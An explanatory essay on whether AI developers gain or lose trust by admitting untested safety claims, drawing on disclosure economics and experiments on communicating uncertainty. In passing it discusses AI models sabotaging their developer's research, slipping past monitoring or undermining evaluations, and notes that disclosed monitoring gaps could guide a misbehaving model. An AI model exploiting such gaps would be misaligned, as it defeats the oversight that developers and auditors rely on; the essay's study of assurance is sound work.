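# Does Admitting Untested Safety Claims Make AI Developers More Trusted?

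## What the documents claim, and what it means to trust them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish long documents about the dangers of those models, such as whether one could help somebody make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or work against the people who run it. Some of the claims in these documents rest on tests, and others on reasoning, experience with earlier models, or the judgment of staff. A developer can leave readers to guess which is which, or it can mark the claims that nobody has tested. Several fields have evidence on whether marking them makes auditors, regulators and researchers believe the developer more or less, though most of it is not about AI.

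### Four kinds of document

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what this might look like for an AI model. In its example, an imaginary developer requires the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to stay below one in ten million. The developer then argues that the model is too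 weak to cause such harm even if it tried, and offers test results as evidence of that weakness.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and how it will respond to them. It applies to the whole company, whereas a safety case applies to one system. Staff, policymakers and critics read it to learn what the company can later be held to, which is sometimes less than they expect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to promise to follow alone. A framework's thresholds also affect decisions about particular models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level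 of cybersecurity capability under its framework, and that OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known limits. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes it from the older model card, which describes a single model's performance and intended uses. A system card is meant to also cover the surrounding product and the setting in which people use it. Its readers range from prospective customers to specialists. Most of its claims are about results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), answers to health questions and deception of users, among other topics. It includes evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety lab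 Apollo Research alongside OpenAI's own. Even these results can change after publication; nineteen days after release, OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much catastrophic risk its current models pose. Anthropic first tried the form in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published alongside an internal review and one by the evaluation group METR. The company now plans a report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it, and it then goes to the board and an oversight trust. The public gets a partly redacted version. The report covers more than a system card does, taking in all the models the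 company has released, the riskier ones it runs only internally, the safeguards around them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

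No experiment can establish Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic bases the rating on smaller claims: that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that an assessment of the model's behaviour found none, that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that it has little ability to reason in ways humans cannot read. The question of what has been tested therefore applies to these claims rather than to the overall rating.

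### Untested, unverified, or just hedged

Take an invented risk report with three claims in it.

| Claim | Who has tested it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses requests for help with nerve agents | Company staff, using 2,000 prompts they have not released | Tested, unverified |
| A filter blocks known jailbreaks | An outside laboratory, hired by the company, which published its results | Tested, verified |
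| Monitoring would catch the model if it sabotaged the company's research | Nobody | Untested, unverified |

A safety claim is untested if the developer has run no test that could have shown it to be false. For example, a year of monitoring without an alarm does not test the claim that the monitor catches sabotage, because a monitor that missed every act of sabotage would also have raised no alarms. To test the claim, staff would have to stage some sabotage and measure how much of it the monitor caught.

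An unverified claim is one that nobody outside the developer has checked, whether or not the developer tested it. The refusal claim may well be true and backed by excellent evidence, but an outsider can't tell without seeing the prompts. The monitoring claim, by contrast, needs an experiment. Outsiders can also check a claim without running an experiment, by reviewing the developer's evidence and reasoning. METR did this with part of Anthropic's February report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

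In practice, claims are often partly tested, and their wording affects how much testing a reader assumes was done. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later amended a passage on monitoring. The amendment narrowed the claim by clarifying that the company's red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find weaknesses, had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole.

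An admitted gap is a statement in a developer's own document that a specific claim is untested, unverified or weakly supported, such as "Nobody has tested whether our monitoring would catch sabotage." A general disclaimer, such as "Evaluations have limits," is true of any report, so it would not help a reader of the invented report tell whether the monitoring claim or the jailbreak claim has weaker support.

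Many statements fall between a general disclaimer and an admission that a specific test is missing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon. This is more specific than a disclaimer because it attaches doubt to a particular claim, but readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a test is missing or existing tests conflict.

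Omissions are even harder to interpret. NTIA found that developers' documents differed so much in what they covered that readers struggled to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a document includes little about testing, the company may be withholding results or may have none. If the company admits that it hasn't tested a claim, readers can tell which is the case, at least for that claim.

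### Three senses of trust

People who say they trust a report can mean different things. Claim credibility is how likely a reader thinks a particular claim is to be true. Developer credibility is how honest and competent a reader expects the developer's statements to be in general. Willingness to act is how ready a reader is to rely on the document when signing an audit opinion, letting a release go ahead, or building further research on the results.

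Admitting a gap can lower a reader's confidence in the untested safeguard while raising trust in the developer's other claims. Suppose a reader of the invented report initially thinks the monitoring is 80 per cent likely to work, assuming that a serious company would have tested it. When the company says that nobody has, the reader's estimate drops to 50 per cent. But the company had an interest in leaving that out, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. The reader may reasonably infer that the company does not hide its gaps, and that it really ran the tests it reports, including the one for refusals. Belief in the refusal claim might then rise from 70 per cent to 80, although the company has offered no new evidence for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described roughly this reaction to a later Anthropic report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He found the news partly alarming but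 came away with a moderately better view overall, provided the company was not leaving out the worst.

The admission can also reduce trust. A developer's credibility depends on competence as well as honesty, and a reader may decide that the company is candid about its monitoring but should never have relied on it without testing it. A reader who cares mainly about competence could then have less confidence in everything else in the report.

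Willingness to act does not follow automatically from either kind of credibility. An auditor may believe the developer is honest and still refuse to sign off, because the developer has admitted that there is no tested claim to approve. Willingness also depends on the stakes. A 50 per cent chance that the monitoring works may be tolerable for a model that drafts emails, but not for one that writes the code used to train its successors.

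More trust is not necessarily better. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the claim or developer is. For example, about four in five of the claims that a reader holds with 80 per cent confidence should turn out to be true. Suppose two developers publish the invented report word for word, including the admitted gap, but one ran the refusal test and the other made up the figures. If the admission leads readers to believe both developers more, it helps them judge the first but misleads them about the second. And if developers learn that admitting gaps earns trust, a company with something serious to hide can admit something minor to gain that trust. A better measure of an admitted gap is whether it helps readers tell reliable developers from unreliable ones, which means that some readers should come away with less trust.

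Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that publication can achieve this alone. They argue that many important details are legitimately confidential, that others take an expert to interpret, and that public documents rarely let outsiders judge whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, ranked by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. So for now, even well-placed outsiders rely a good deal on what the developer chooses to say, and have to depend on its credibility for what they can't inspect.

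### Who has to decide whether to believe them

Auditors, meaning any outside reviewers with privileged access, need to see the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Anthropic wants its external reviewers to judge whether a risk report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It plans to ask for their public comments within 30 days. On a timetable like that, it helps if a developer admits that a test was not done, because reviewers then don't have to search for it.

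A regulator has to decide whether each of several companies has met its obligations, which in some places now include legal duties to publish. It therefore needs documents in a standard form and claims definite enough to enforce. Having to compare companies also makes admissions awkward to use. If one developer marks its untested claims and its competitor says nothing, the first will look worse on paper, even if its testing was more thorough.

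Researchers outside the companies usually have only the public version, and redactions can remove the details about methods they need to repeat a test or dispute what it shows. Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public text could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Its policy requires a full external review when such a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The company's oversight trust can also require an outside review of all or part of a risk report, though that review may stay private.

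Most of the evidence on how readers like these respond to admitted gaps comes from outside AI, from company accounts, scientific papers, and the engineering of aircraft and power stations, so it needs careful handling. Financial auditing has settled procedures and an established profession, while Anthropic describes external review of its risk reports as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that use them routinely, although most practitioners think they do and critics warn of false assurance.

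Feakins and colleagues object more specifically to borrowing safety cases from other industries. Advocates of safety cases for AI point to their record in those industries, but engineers there develop the case alongside the system, from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly argue, once the model exists, that testing has found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and a simulated bird strike is one check among many. An engineer who admits that one claim about an engine is untested can therefore still point to the design. An AI developer whose case consists largely of tests on a finished model has much less other support for the claim, so the same admission ought to lower belief in it by more.

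## What a reader should infer from an admitted gap: the theory of disclosure

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and company managers in place of AI developers. One side knows something and chooses whether to reveal it, and the other side must decide what to infer from silence. Under strict assumptions, it should infer bad news. Several of those assumptions don't hold for AI safety reports, which is the main reason a reader can learn anything from an admitted gap.

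### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that it holds between 0 and 100, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as they like but cannot lie, because anybody can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even one apple could have got a better price by saying "at least one". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller may therefore as well state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has no reputation to protect.

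Economists call the process unravelling because the best members of the silent group leave it first, followed by the next best. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an observer should expect a silent student to have an average of 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 is then better off revealing. Once they do, the expected average of a silent student falls to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals too, and so on down to the bottom.

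Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of this result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as possible. The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything.

An AI developer's test results are the equivalent of the salesman's data. If unravelling worked perfectly, the developer would show every test that supported a claim, and readers would assume the worst about any claim that came without one. Explicitly admitting that a claim was untested would then not harm the developer, and readers would learn very little from it, because they would already have assumed the worst.

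Milgrom acknowledges that the result requires the buyer to be able to check each item and also, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't check that statement when it comes from an AI developer, and Brundage and colleagues say something close to this about published documents in general. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. A reader could draw the same inference about a developer that runs forty evaluations and puts ten in its summary.

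### How silence keeps its cover

Managers often have information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without affecting the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why they withhold it. In the explanation that other economists adopted, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A silent manager may be uninformed and running an average firm, or may be hiding bad news. Investors therefore set a price between what those two firms would be worth, and managers with bad news stay silent because disclosing it would lower their price.

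The effect is large even when most people are informed. Suppose half of Smith's students have not yet received their grades. Everyone with a grade below about 2.83 now stays silent. The students without grades average 3.0 and the silent low scorers average about 2.4, so the silent group as a whole averages about 2.83. If only one student in ten lacks a grade, roughly the bottom quarter of the others still stay silent.

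A reader who finds no test result beside a safety claim cannot tell whether the developer ran no test or buried a failed one. A developer that admits the gap is trying to say that it has nothing to reveal, which the uninformed manager in Dye's model cannot credibly say. If readers believe the admission, they stop suspecting that developer of burying a failed test and have more reason to suspect the developers that stayed silent. But a developer that did bury a failed test can make the same admission, and it has a motive to, because an untested safeguard looks better than one that failed. A developer can prove that it ran a test by producing the results, but proving that it ran none is much harder and would mean letting someone inspect its internal records.

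Managers may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a manager releases information only when it is good enough to pass a threshold set by the cost of disclosure. Everybody knows that the manager is informed, but revealing a mediocre result gains too little to justify the cost. If revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.2 grade points, students with grades below 2.4 stay silent, and others correctly expect their grades to average about 2.2. If it costs one full point, nobody reveals a grade.

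AI developers have real reasons of this kind to withhold results. Details of how a model performed on biological weapons tests could help someone build a weapon, so a result left out of the public version may be a good one. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the sender the same amount whatever it reveals, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticised. The assumption fits admitted gaps badly, because the harm from admitting a gap probably rises with how serious the gap is. A developer that names a part of its network where nobody has tested the monitoring, for example, has told an attacker, or a misbehaving model, where to go. Developers therefore probably have their best excuse for silence about the gaps that readers would most want to know about.

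How outsiders should respond to a developer's silence depends on the reason for it. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that shares in their model trade below expected cash flows when disclosure is costly, but can trade above them when investors doubt whether the manager is informed. For a safety report, a confidential review can avoid the cost of publication, but outsiders who doubt whether a test exists need access to the records.

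In both Dye's model and Verrecchia's, a sender with bad enough news keeps quiet, and an admitted gap is usually bad news. Yet managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that these models cannot explain how often companies forecast it. In the models, managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit over news they withheld. A developer that expects to publish a risk report every few months has a similar reason to care about more than how the current one is received.

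### Ten claims, three of them marked

The following example uses invented numbers to show how an admission changes what readers believe. Half of developers are candid and mark every untested claim in their reports, while the other half mark none. Each report has ten claims, and both kinds of developer have tested any given claim with probability 0.7. Tested claims are true 95 per cent of the time and untested ones 60 per cent. Readers know all of this, but not which kind of developer wrote the report they are reading.

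Before opening the report, a reader's credence in any one claim, meaning the probability they give it, should be

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845.

Suppose the report has no marks. A candid developer would produce such a report only if it had tested all ten claims, which happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The report therefore almost certainly comes from a glossing developer, so the reader's credence in each claim is almost unchanged, at 0.848.

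Now suppose that the report has three marks. Only a candid developer marks anything, so the reader can take the marks at face value. Credence rises to 0.95 for each of the seven unmarked claims and falls to 0.60 for each of the three marked ones. The average is

(7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.845.

With the marks, the reader believes some claims more than others, but the average belief is no higher. A report with a different number of marks would have a different average, such as 0.915 with one mark or 0.775 with five. But across all the reports that these developers publish, weighted by how often each kind appears, the average is still 0.845.

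Suppose a reader updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Their credence before opening a report equals the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If they expected to become more confident whatever the report contained, they should have been more confident to begin with. This is true under any disclosure policy.

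Disclosure can still help the discloser, because people change what they do only when their belief crosses a threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both start by thinking that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, and without more evidence the judge would always acquit. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It implicates 60 per cent of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and exactly half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. Averaged across all defendants, the judge's belief in guilt remains 30 per cent.

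A regulator with a fixed standard of proof would behave in the same way. If it accepts only claims in which its credence is at least 0.90, it accepts none from the report without marks and seven from the report with three marks. If its threshold is 0.80, it accepts all ten claims from the unmarked report but only seven from the marked one. In this example, admitting gaps helps a developer with a demanding reader and hurts it with a lenient one.

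A developer's credibility can change much more than that of its average claim. A reader who gave an unknown developer a 50 per cent chance of being candid would raise that to 100 per cent after seeing three marks and lower it to about 3 per cent after seeing none. Candid developers gain as much credibility as glossing ones lose. The example also assumes that candid developers test no more of their claims than glossing developers. If candid developers tested 80 per cent and glossing developers 60 per cent, the claims in a typical candid report, with two marks, would average 0.88, and those in a report with no marks about 0.82. The candid developer would then gain credibility both for itself and for its claims, though the average across the industry would still be 0.845.

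### When glossing developers learn to mark

Suppose that every glossing developer, seeing that marks earn belief, now marks three claims at random, regardless of which ones it has tested. A reader again sees a report with three marks. A candid developer has exactly three untested claims with probability 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.27, where 120 is the number of ways to pick three claims from ten. A glossing developer always shows three marks. The chance that the author is candid is therefore

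(0.5 × 0.27) / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.21.

In a glossing developer's report the marks mean nothing, so every claim has the original credence of 0.845. The reader has to mix the two cases:

- unmarked claim: 0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.845 ≈ 0.87
- marked claim: 0.21 × 0.60 + 0.79 × 0.845 ≈ 0.79

| What the reader sees | Credence, unmarked claim | Credence, marked claim | Average over ten claims | Chance the developer is candid |
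|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks, and only candid developers use them | 0.85 | none marked | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Three marks, and only candid developers use them | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 | 1.00 |
| Three marks, and glossing developers imitate them | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.845 | 0.21 |

The candid developer has done nothing differently, but its marks have lost most of their value. The difference in credence between a marked and an unmarked claim has shrunk from 0.35 to about 0.07, and the demanding regulator, whose threshold is 0.90, no longer accepts any of the ten claims. Readers also think the developer is less likely to be candid than they did before reading the report. This drop depends on the imitators all marking three claims. If they varied the number as candid developers do, the chance of candour would stay at 50 per cent and credence in an unmarked claim would be about 0.90, still well short of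 0.95.

Marking at random is also a crude form of imitation, because some of the marks are false and an inspector could catch them by finding the tests. Suppose instead that every glossing developer with at least one untested claim admits one real but harmless gap and doesn't mention the rest. A report with a single mark then has only an 11 per cent chance of coming from a candid developer, and credence in its unmarked claims is about 0.88. Because everything the imitator wrote is true, a rule against false statements would not prevent this, though a duty to list every untested claim might.

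An admission loses its value when a dishonest developer can make it as easily as an honest one. It has to be harder for the dishonest developer to make, for example because auditors compare it with the company's test records, or because regulators and courts punish misleading omissions. Grossman offers warranties as another solution for goods whose quality buyers cannot check. A full warranty costs a manufacturer of unreliable cars more than a manufacturer of good ones, because it expects to pay out more often. Buyers with a full warranty don't need to judge the car's quality, and they can treat anything less than a full warranty as a warning.

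An AI developer could do something similar for a jailbreak filter by promising a large payment to anyone who breaks it. It is hard to see how this would work for claims about sabotage or mass-casualty weapons, because Grossman's warranty requires a breakdown that both sides can easily observe, and nobody observes sabotage that slips past the monitoring. Compensation would also be little comfort after a catastrophe. For these claims, imitation is easiest to prevent where someone outside the company can look at the records.

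### Do people read silence correctly?

All of these calculations assume that readers allow for what a sender leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more cash for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

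The game meets the conditions for unravelling. Every receiver knew that the sender had a number, and revealing it was free. A sender with a 5 should reveal it, which gives a sender with a 4 a reason to reveal too, and the same reasoning continues down to 1. Receivers should therefore assume that a silent sender has a 1.

Senders revealed favourable numbers, as expected, but withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling stopped partway. They had good reason to withhold, because many receivers guessed too high after silence. The right guess was the average of the numbers that senders actually withheld. When the researchers asked players what they believed, senders were accurate on average about how receivers would respond, and receivers' stated beliefs matched their high guesses. A later paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, attributes the receivers' error to partly ignoring the link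 between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to show.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety reports mostly lack such feedback too. They seldom learn whether an unmarked claim was tested, and they may never learn whether a claim about a rare disaster was true. Professional auditors may well be warier than the players in this game. The game also involved only silence, whereas persuasion researchers have studied how readers respond when a writer states a doubt outright.

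Readers who assume that any unmarked claim has passed a test would change the incentives in the ten-claim example a good deal. In the version without imitators, they would give every claim in a glossing developer's report a credence of 0.95, when about 0.85 would be right. The candid developer with three marks would still average 0.845, about 0.10 lower than if it had marked nothing. If half of readers think this way and the other half reason correctly, a report with no marks averages about 0.90. A developer with one untested claim still does slightly better by admitting it, at 0.915, but a developer with two or more would be believed more if it admitted none of them.

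## Experiments on readers who are told what is uncertain

Psychologists and communication researchers have tested how people react when a writer states a doubt outright. They usually assign readers at random to one of two versions of a text, which differ only in whether a claim comes with a doubt. Any difference between the groups' answers is then due to the doubt or to chance. The most useful experiments ask separately about the claim and about its source, which correspond to claim credibility and developer credibility in an AI report. The texts covered topics such as unemployment, cancer and vaccines. None of the experiments described here used an AI safety document, so their results apply to risk reports only by analogy.

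Many of these experiments report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When *d* is 0.2, about 58 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 per cent when there is no effect.

### A range, or a sentence saying the number may be off

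van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, began with 1,122 people who each read a short text containing one figure. It gave the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. In the unemployment text, one group read only that an official report put the total at 1,484,000. Another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The topic made no meaningful difference, so the averages below combine all three.

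| Average rating | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the group's four online experiments, with 4,249 participants, the sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and barely affected trust in the source.

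The researchers then repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered questions about the unemployment rate it reported. Some had read that the rate was 3.9 per cent, and others that it was an estimated 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. This is good evidence that ranges do little harm to trust outside the laboratory. But the BBC test did not include the more damaging sentence. The only version that used words alone added "estimated", which readers in the laboratory had not taken as a sign of uncertainty.

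Another experiment halved or doubled the width of the range, and replaced "somewhat" in "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot". Readers did not find the number significantly more uncertain when the stated doubt was larger. They seem to have responded more to the presence and wording of the doubt than to its size, because they had nothing to compare it to. Newcomers to AI risk reports may have the same trouble telling minor gaps from serious ones.

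A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), again found in two studies that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did, but it lowered trust in the source in only one. The paper suggests ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known risk to an unknown one, as an explanation.

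The most reassuring result in this literature concerns numerical ranges, so it does not carry over to untested claims. A developer that has tried 2,000 dangerous prompts can report that the model refused 97 per cent of them, with an uncertainty range of about 96 to 98 per cent. If nobody has tested whether monitoring catches sabotage, the developer has no such range to report. Staff could offer a probability, but that would be a judgment, and readers would want to know its basis.

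The vague sentence is a closer but still imperfect match. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review by the same group (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), separates direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. The 2020 experiments varied only direct uncertainty, such as "the figure could be higher or lower." The researchers left indirect uncertainty, such as "nobody has tested this," for future work.

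### Disagreement does the most damage

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) collected 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. They sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty the text expressed, including numerical error, gaps in knowledge, and disagreement among experts or findings. Disagreement accounted for most of the harmful effects, such as weaker belief or lower credibility, and never had a positive effect. They found only positive or null effects from numerical ranges and probabilities.

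That last result has some exceptions. Gustafson and Rice's list includes a 1995 paper by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) also describes a study of an acne drug's side effects, in which a range made the messenger less credible than a single figure did. When the range was narrow, though, a local clinician kept their credibility and a drug company did not. Gustafson and Rice warn that many of the samples were very small and that journals may have favoured striking results.

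They suggest three reasons why disagreement is worse. People seem to dislike conflict more than ambiguity. Readers may also go by a rough average of expert opinion, which a report of disagreement shifts. And disagreement is the only one of these doubts that implies some experts or evidence point the other way. In AI, a published review that disputes a developer's argument, as METR's did over automated research, creates this kind of doubt. A developer that admits the weakness beforehand may turn a disagreement into a gap that both sides acknowledge. That would be a good reason to admit it first, provided that gaps in knowledge reduce trust less than disagreement does.

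### What an admission of missing knowledge costs

Gustafson and Rice's evidence on missing knowledge is mixed. They list six publications with positive effects and seven with negative ones, counting one publication in both groups. The results are a little clearer when separated by what the experiments measured. Four of the seven negative results were falls in certainty, either readers' own or the certainty they attributed to scientists. An honest admission may be expected to lower certainty in this way.

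Perceived credibility rose in two of the listed publications, one with 601 students reading about cancer research and one with 750 adults reading about earthquake risk. It fell in two others with larger samples. One used a representative sample of 2,701 people reading about vaccines, and the other was van der Bles and colleagues' set of experiments, which counts here because Gustafson and Rice class the vague sentence as missing knowledge. Gretton and Mastroianni class the same sentence as numerical uncertainty put into words. That would leave two rises and one fall, so the tally depends too much on classification to settle the question.

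It also combines admissions of very different strength. In an earlier experiment with 2,214 participants, Gustafson and Rice added phrases such as "although much remains unknown and more research is still needed" to news stories. This had no significant effect on beliefs or intentions. The phrase is a general disclaimer that would fit almost any science story, and readers appear to have treated it as one.

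Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, tested something closer to admitting a gap in the evidence. In the last of their five studies, 679 people from a census-matched sample each read one of four versions of an interview with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. One version was neutral. In another, the scientist showed personal humility, for example by being willing to change their mind and share credit. In the third, the scientist described limits of the study's methods, and in the fourth, limits of its results.

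| Version of the interview | Belief in the research | Trust in the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.39 | 6.05 |
| Personal humility | 5.32 | 6.17 |
| Limits of the methods | 5.02 | 6.15 |
| Limits of the results | 4.89 | 6.28 |

Naming the limits lowered belief in the research by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. Trust in the scientist did not differ significantly between versions, although the test narrowly missed the usual threshold. Trust may have had little room to rise, because every average was already above six on a seven-point scale. This experiment is the best guide here to how readers respond to an admitted gap. It suggests that the admission makes readers doubt the claim it qualifies, as it should, without much changing their trust in the source.

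The personal-humility version is more troubling because it made the scientist seem humbler without reducing belief in the research, and it included nothing about what might be wrong with the study. In earlier experiments, Koetke and colleagues found larger benefits from a humble image. In one, 317 people read about an invented researcher working on treatments for long COVID. A colleague described her either as not afraid "to admit when she doesn't yet know something" or as not afraid to assert what she knows. Trust averaged 6.43 for the humble description, 6.17 for a neutral one and 5.62 for the assertive one. The humble score was not significantly higher than the neutral one, so most of the gap between the humble and assertive scores came from readers trusting the researcher less when she seemed arrogant. In the next experiment, about a psychologist who studied conversation across political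 divides, trust was higher for the humble description than for the neutral one (6.46 versus 5.98).

An AI developer could copy the humble tone without identifying a single untested claim. If readers reward that tone but mark down the specific claims a developer admits are weak, the developer has a reason to write "we are still learning" instead of "we have not tested the monitoring".

Most of the limitations that readers were told about in these experiments also left some evidence for the claim. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which a scientist said an estimate of how common long COVID was had "limited significance". Trust in that scientist fell, although separate ratings of the scientist's integrity, goodwill and competence did not. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect the doubt was too strong, and they call for research on the difference between hedges that temper a claim and hedges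 that negate it. Calling a claim "untested" comes close to negating it when there is little other evidence for it. Belief in such a claim might fall further than it did in Koetke and colleagues' interview.

### Whether the source or a critic says it

For his dissertation, *Simplifying Science*, Jakob Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates cancer news articles that expressed no, little or much uncertainty. The articles attributed the uncertainty either to the scientists who did the research or to scientists who were not involved. Readers rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when the articles expressed more uncertainty and the scientists who did the research disclosed it themselves. Jensen's 2008 paper, based on 601 students, reports the same gain in trust and no change in perceived expertise.

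The result weakened when researchers repeated the experiment with people recruited in shopping malls. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, hedging by the scientist responsible for the research raised the journalist's credibility in the repeat, but not the scientist's. Students may respond unusually well to caveats, or the original effect may have been partly due to chance.

*Disclose your flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) reports an experiment with a science blog. In this line of work, either the blogger or another expert raises the criticism, according to notes on a talk by Bromme, *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*. Readers rated the blogger as less expert when a flaw was revealed than when none was. But they rated the blogger higher on integrity and goodwill when the blogger pointed out the flaw than when someone else did. Ratings of honesty and competence moved in opposite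 directions, as Johnson and Slovic had found with ranges. In Koetke and colleagues' interview study, ratings of integrity and goodwill differed slightly between versions, but ratings of expertise did not.

Admitting a gap in safety testing therefore looks much better when compared with having a critic expose it than when compared with saying nothing. A developer that expects METR or a regulator to find the gap within weeks has a strong reason to disclose it first. If no outsider will ever look for it, these results give the developer little reason to admit it, and perhaps some reason not to if its readers care mostly about competence.

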